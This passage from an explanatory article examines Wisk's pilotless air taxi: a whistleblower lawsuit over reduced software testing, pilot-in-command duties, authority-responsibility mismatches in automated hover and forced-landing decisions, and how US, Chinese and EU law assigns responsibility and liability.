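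O'Neill filed two internal safety reports. In February 2025, she reported that the software did not comply with the FAA's testing requirements. In March, she alleged that leaders had decided to reduce testing to meet the deadline. Wisk fired her less than two weeks later. According to the lawsuit, her manager said she had created an environment that "hinders collaboration" and had caused inefficiencies and delays.

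The lawsuit also includes a message in which a senior engineer told Wisk's then chief executive that the software was "in a terrible state". Wisk did not respond to The Seattle Times, which first reported the case, and Boeing declined to comment. Walsh (2026) reports in *Former Wisk Manager Sues Over Alleged eVTOL Software Testing Issues* that Wisk later declined to comment because of the litigation, and that the claims have not been proven in court.

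Wisk made the first flight in December 2025, about nine months after O'Neill left, so it may have fixed some or all of the problems she described. The flight carried no passengers, and the FAA has yet to certify the aircraft. Her allegations, if true, would be most worrying for certification and passenger flights. Disorganized code is hard to trace to its requirements, and successful test flights would not make up for missing tests. The FAA could address this before the court rules by examining the test records and asking Wisk to repeat any tests it had shortened.

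## Who decides in flight and who is responsible

If Wisk convinces the FAA that its software is safe, its aircraft will make some decisions that nobody can reverse. Aviation law still assigns each flight a single pilot in command, who has final authority and is responsible for the result. That arrangement suits someone who can see a problem and act on it, but it is harder to apply to a person on the ground who is supervising three aircraft or cannot override the computers.

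### The legal duties of the pilot in command

Part 91 of the US aviation regulations (eCFR, the government's online code, as of August 2026) makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the operation of the aircraft and the final authority over it. The pilot decides whether the aircraft is fit to fly and must end the flight if a mechanical, electrical or structural fault makes it unairworthy. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may break any rule in Part 91 to the extent needed to deal with it, though the FAA can ask for a written report afterward. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, compares this power to that of a ship's captain in the days of sail.

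International rules are similar. Annex 2 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, makes the pilot in command responsible for following the rules of the air "whether manipulating the controls or not". The pilot therefore remains responsible when the autopilot is flying. Article 8 of the treaty requires an aircraft without a pilot to have special authorization from each country it flies over.

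Under the eCFR's rules for large charter flights, the company is responsible for operational control, the authority over starting, conducting and ending a flight. The pilot in command is responsible for the safety of the people on board, the cargo and the airplane. Boeing expects companies flying pilotless air taxis to hold the same kinds of operating certificate as today's airlines and charter companies.

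These duties become harder to carry out as the person moves away from the aircraft and its controls:

| Duty or power | Pilot on the ground | One person with several aircraft | No way to override the automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether the aircraft is fit to fly | Relies on sensors and ground crew | Has less time for each check | Can still refuse the flight before takeoff |
| Ending the flight after a fault | Can order a landing while the command link works | May notice the fault late | Depends on the aircraft to land by itself |
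| Breaking a rule in an emergency | Can do so while the link works | May have to choose which aircraft to help first | Can't go beyond what the designers programmed |

The power to break rules in an emergency is the hardest to transfer to a machine. If an air taxi lost its link and crossed a closed area to reach the only landing site within range, it would be following a procedure that someone wrote months earlier. The FAA could approve that procedure in advance, but the decision to break the rule would then belong to the designers and the FAA, even if the supervisor were still the pilot in command on paper.

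Boeing's plan for Wisk states that supervisors will not function as remote pilots, but also that each flight will be able to meet the existing definition of a pilot and a pilot's responsibilities. The supervisor is responsible for the aircraft from accepting the flight plan to the end of the flight, but can't override it if the link drops and doesn't approve its urgent avoidance maneuvers. A fairer rule would hold supervisors responsible for the plans they accept, the commands they give and the alerts they ignore, but not for what an aircraft does when they can't reach it.

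### When one agent acts and another answers

Neogi and colleagues call it a mismatch between authority and responsibility when one agent, a person or a machine, carries out an action but another has to answer for the outcome. The second agent must then monitor the first, which is an extra task. Pritchett's group studied such arrangements in the NASA-funded project that produced the simulated cookie deliveries.

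The automated hover mode is a good example, because one proposed version engages by itself below a certain speed over the ground. Suppose that speed is 20 knots, and an air taxi is approaching a rooftop pad at an airspeed of 35 knots. A 15-knot headwind brings its ground speed down to the limit while the pad is still 100 meters away. The mode engages and slows the aircraft by 2.5 knots per second, the rate NASA planned for its approach study. The aircraft stops after eight seconds, having covered this distance:

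distance = v² ÷ (2a) = 10.3² ÷ (2 × 1.29) ≈ 41 meters

Here v is the ground speed in meters per second and a is the deceleration in meters per second squared. The air taxi is now hovering almost 60 meters short of the pad, perhaps over a street, and draining its battery.

The pilot did not choose to stop there but is still responsible for the flight. To prevent the early stop, the pilot would have had to watch the ground speed, the mode indicator and the predicted stopping point, just when looking outside is most useful. A tailwind causes the opposite problem. At an airspeed of 15 knots with a 10-knot tailwind, the aircraft is still moving at 25 knots over the ground, so a pilot who assumes the mode has engaged could overshoot the pad.

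Designers can reduce the mismatch by changing who starts the mode. A pilot who has to press a button to engage it has both the authority and the responsibility. If the mode engages by itself but announces the change and lets the pilot cancel it with the stick, the pilot has to monitor it but can correct a mistake. If the pilot can't cancel it, the pilot can notice a mistake but not correct it, so it makes more sense to hold the manufacturer responsible for where the aircraft stops.

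A supervisor with three aircraft would have three such modes to monitor. Boeing plans to have software do the routine monitoring. This would save the supervisor work, but the supervisor would then rely on one automated system to check another and still be responsible for both.

### A forced landing near people

The mismatch is most serious when every available choice could kill someone. Suppose an air taxi with four people on board has lost several motors and can't reach a prepared landing site. It can come down on a level sports field with 20 people on it, or on an empty construction site covered in rubble. The risks below are invented:

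| | Sports field | Construction site |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of death for each person on board | 2% | 10% |
| Risk of death for each person on the ground | 1% | Nobody there |
| Expected deaths on board | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Expected deaths on the ground | 0.20 | 0 |
| Total expected deaths | 0.28 | 0.40 |

A rule that minimizes total deaths would choose the field. A rule against endangering bystanders to protect passengers, who accepted some risk by boarding, would choose the construction site. Designers could also give a bystander's death a weight, w, relative to a passenger's. The two sites are equally bad when:

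0.08 + 0.20w = 0.40, so w = 1.6

With any higher weight, the aircraft should choose the construction site. The choice depends as much on the information as on the weight. Even if every death counts equally, the construction site becomes the better choice once more than 32 people are on the field, so a camera that missed some of them could reverse the decision.

The three arrangements differ in who makes this choice and what they know:

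| | Who chooses | Information | Who answers for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot on board | The pilot, if there is time | The view outside, instruments, passengers | The pilot in command |
| Ground supervisor | Automation starts a response, and the supervisor can override it while the link works | Data from the aircraft and the site database, with a delay | The supervisor under Boeing's plan, even if there was too little time to override |
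| Aircraft alone | Software, using priorities its designers set | Onboard sensors and the stored database | Unsettled; most plausibly the operator or manufacturer |

*The Necessity of a Human Pilot in eVTOL* supports leaving the final decision to a person. Aerofugia's engineers write that current regulations do not explicitly define how an autonomous system should make such a trade-off or clearly assign responsibility for a decision an algorithm makes alone. They also consider the ethical judgment hard to reduce to rules. A person can use details that no designer thought to include, such as the fact that people on the field are already running toward the exits.

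This is a reasonable description of current practice, but Aerofugia's engineers don't show that a person would choose better. A pilot with a few seconds to decide also has to weigh the people on board against those on the ground, and nobody can examine that judgment beforehand. The pilot's own life is at stake too, which could bias the choice toward the sports field. A supervisor doesn't have that bias but can't look out of the window. The engineers discuss these ethical and legal questions but leave them out of their safety calculations.

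The alternative is to settle the priorities during design and have the regulator approve them. Boeing's plan takes a step in this direction, in that the automation may choose the best emergency site based on the aircraft's remaining energy and the information it has about each site. Engineers could test such a rule on thousands of imagined emergencies, and the public could object to it before anyone was in danger. The regulator would have to approve a value for w, or an equivalent rule, which may be politically difficult. The rule would also depend on how accurately the aircraft counts the people on the field.

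Designers of an aircraft that can lose its link can't avoid this question, because the software will sometimes have to choose alone. Even software that picks the nearest flat surface is applying a priority that nobody has examined. There is therefore a stronger case for an approved default that a person can override when the link works and there is time to look at both sites. Surveying enough empty landing sites along each route would make the choice rarer and would probably save more lives than refining the value of w.

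### Responsibility of the pilot, the operator and the manufacturer

Responsibility for following safety rules is separate from liability for compensation. The pilots of the Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX had final authority over their flight, but in 2021 Boeing accepted liability for compensating the victims' families. Likewise, the FAA could take action against an air taxi supervisor while the company or manufacturer pays for the damage.

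US law currently makes a remote pilot responsible for most small commercial drones. Part 107 of the regulations, which covers drones under 55 pounds, requires a remote pilot in command who can direct the aircraft well enough to comply with the rules, and normally allows that person only one drone at a time. Operators have needed individual waivers or exemptions to fly beyond the pilot's sight (Crowell & Moring, *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments*, 2025).

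The FAA's proposed Part 108 rule would create a different arrangement for routine drone flights beyond visual line of sight. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, operators of higher-risk flights would need an operations supervisor, who is responsible for overall safety, and flight coordinators, who oversee the aircraft and step in if necessary. Neither role would require a pilot certificate. The FAA would decide case by case whether an operator may fly several drones at once.

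DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) calls the proposed framework a "corporate responsibility model" because the operating company has primary responsibility for safety. However, Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained* quotes proposed wording that makes the operations supervisor "directly responsible" and the final authority for all the company's drones. This is close to the wording for a pilot in command, but the supervisor is responsible for a whole fleet and may not be watching a flight when it goes wrong.

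The FAA reasons that the pilot's role will keep shrinking as drones rely more on technology, as quoted in DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025). According to DLA Piper (2025), operators and industry groups objected that coordinators would give only high-level commands through automated systems, which would remove human intervention as a safety backstop. This objection is stronger for passenger aircraft than for a small parcel drone, which can often land on a lawn without hurting anyone.

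The FAA has until December 7, 2026, to issue the final version of Part 108. The rule went to the White House for review on July 10 and was still there as the deadline approached, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* reports that a Transportation Department official said in July the final version would be very close to the published proposal. The proposal would allow aircraft weighing up to 1,320 pounds to fly no higher than 400 feet, and the FAA does not list passenger transport among the proposed uses. A Wisk air taxi would therefore remain subject to Part 91, including its rule on the pilot in command.

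China also relies on the operating company, and already does so for passenger aircraft. In March 2025 its regulator issued the first operator certificates for pilotless passenger aircraft to an EHang subsidiary and an EHang joint venture in Hefei. Both companies were still running trial services in mid-2026. EHang's remote operators can fly the aircraft manually, so they have more of the authority that goes with responsibility than Wisk's supervisors would. EHang also has a stake in both companies, which leaves less room for the operator and the manufacturer to blame each other than if the operators were independent.

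The European Union has part of a framework for air taxis with no pilot on board. Its 2019 drone regulation puts drone flights that carry people in a "certified" category, which requires the aircraft and operator to be approved and, where applicable, the remote pilot to be licensed. For some lower-risk drone flights in which nobody can intervene, the operator may assign the remote pilot's tasks to others instead of naming a pilot. But the EU's 2024 air taxi rules cover only aircraft with a pilot on board, so they don't settle who would be in command without one.

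European law is clearer about compensation. Airlines must compensate passengers for injury or death up to a set limit, even if the airline was not at fault. A new product liability directive, due to apply to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, explicitly covers software. An injured person will be able to claim from a manufacturer for a defect without proving negligence. Manufacturers can generally still avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. They might use this defense when machine-learning software fails in an unforeseen way.

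Each way of placing responsibility has a weakness. A remote pilot has a personal reason to be careful but may take the blame for a machine that nobody could have stopped. An operating company controls staffing, maintenance and the number of aircraft per supervisor, but it has a commercial reason to keep flying, and employees without a pilot's legal authority may find it harder to refuse a doubtful flight. The pilots' unions want to protect the independence to refuse. A manufacturer controls how the software behaves but not whether an operator keeps its landing-site database current.

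The law could instead hold each party responsible for what it controlled, while requiring the operator to compensate victims first and recover the money from others later. In the forced-landing case, the operator would be at fault if an outdated database had listed the sports field as closed. The manufacturer would be at fault if the camera software had missed the people on it. If a supervisor had overridden a sound decision to land at the construction site, the supervisor and the company would have to explain why.

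Investigators could tell these cases apart only with a record of what the aircraft detected, which options it evaluated and who could override it at each moment. Under Part 108, operators would have to record each flight's path and assigned personnel, and manufacturers would keep test and safety data. Pilotless air taxis would need much more detailed records of the automation's decisions, stored where a crash or a lost link could not erase them.
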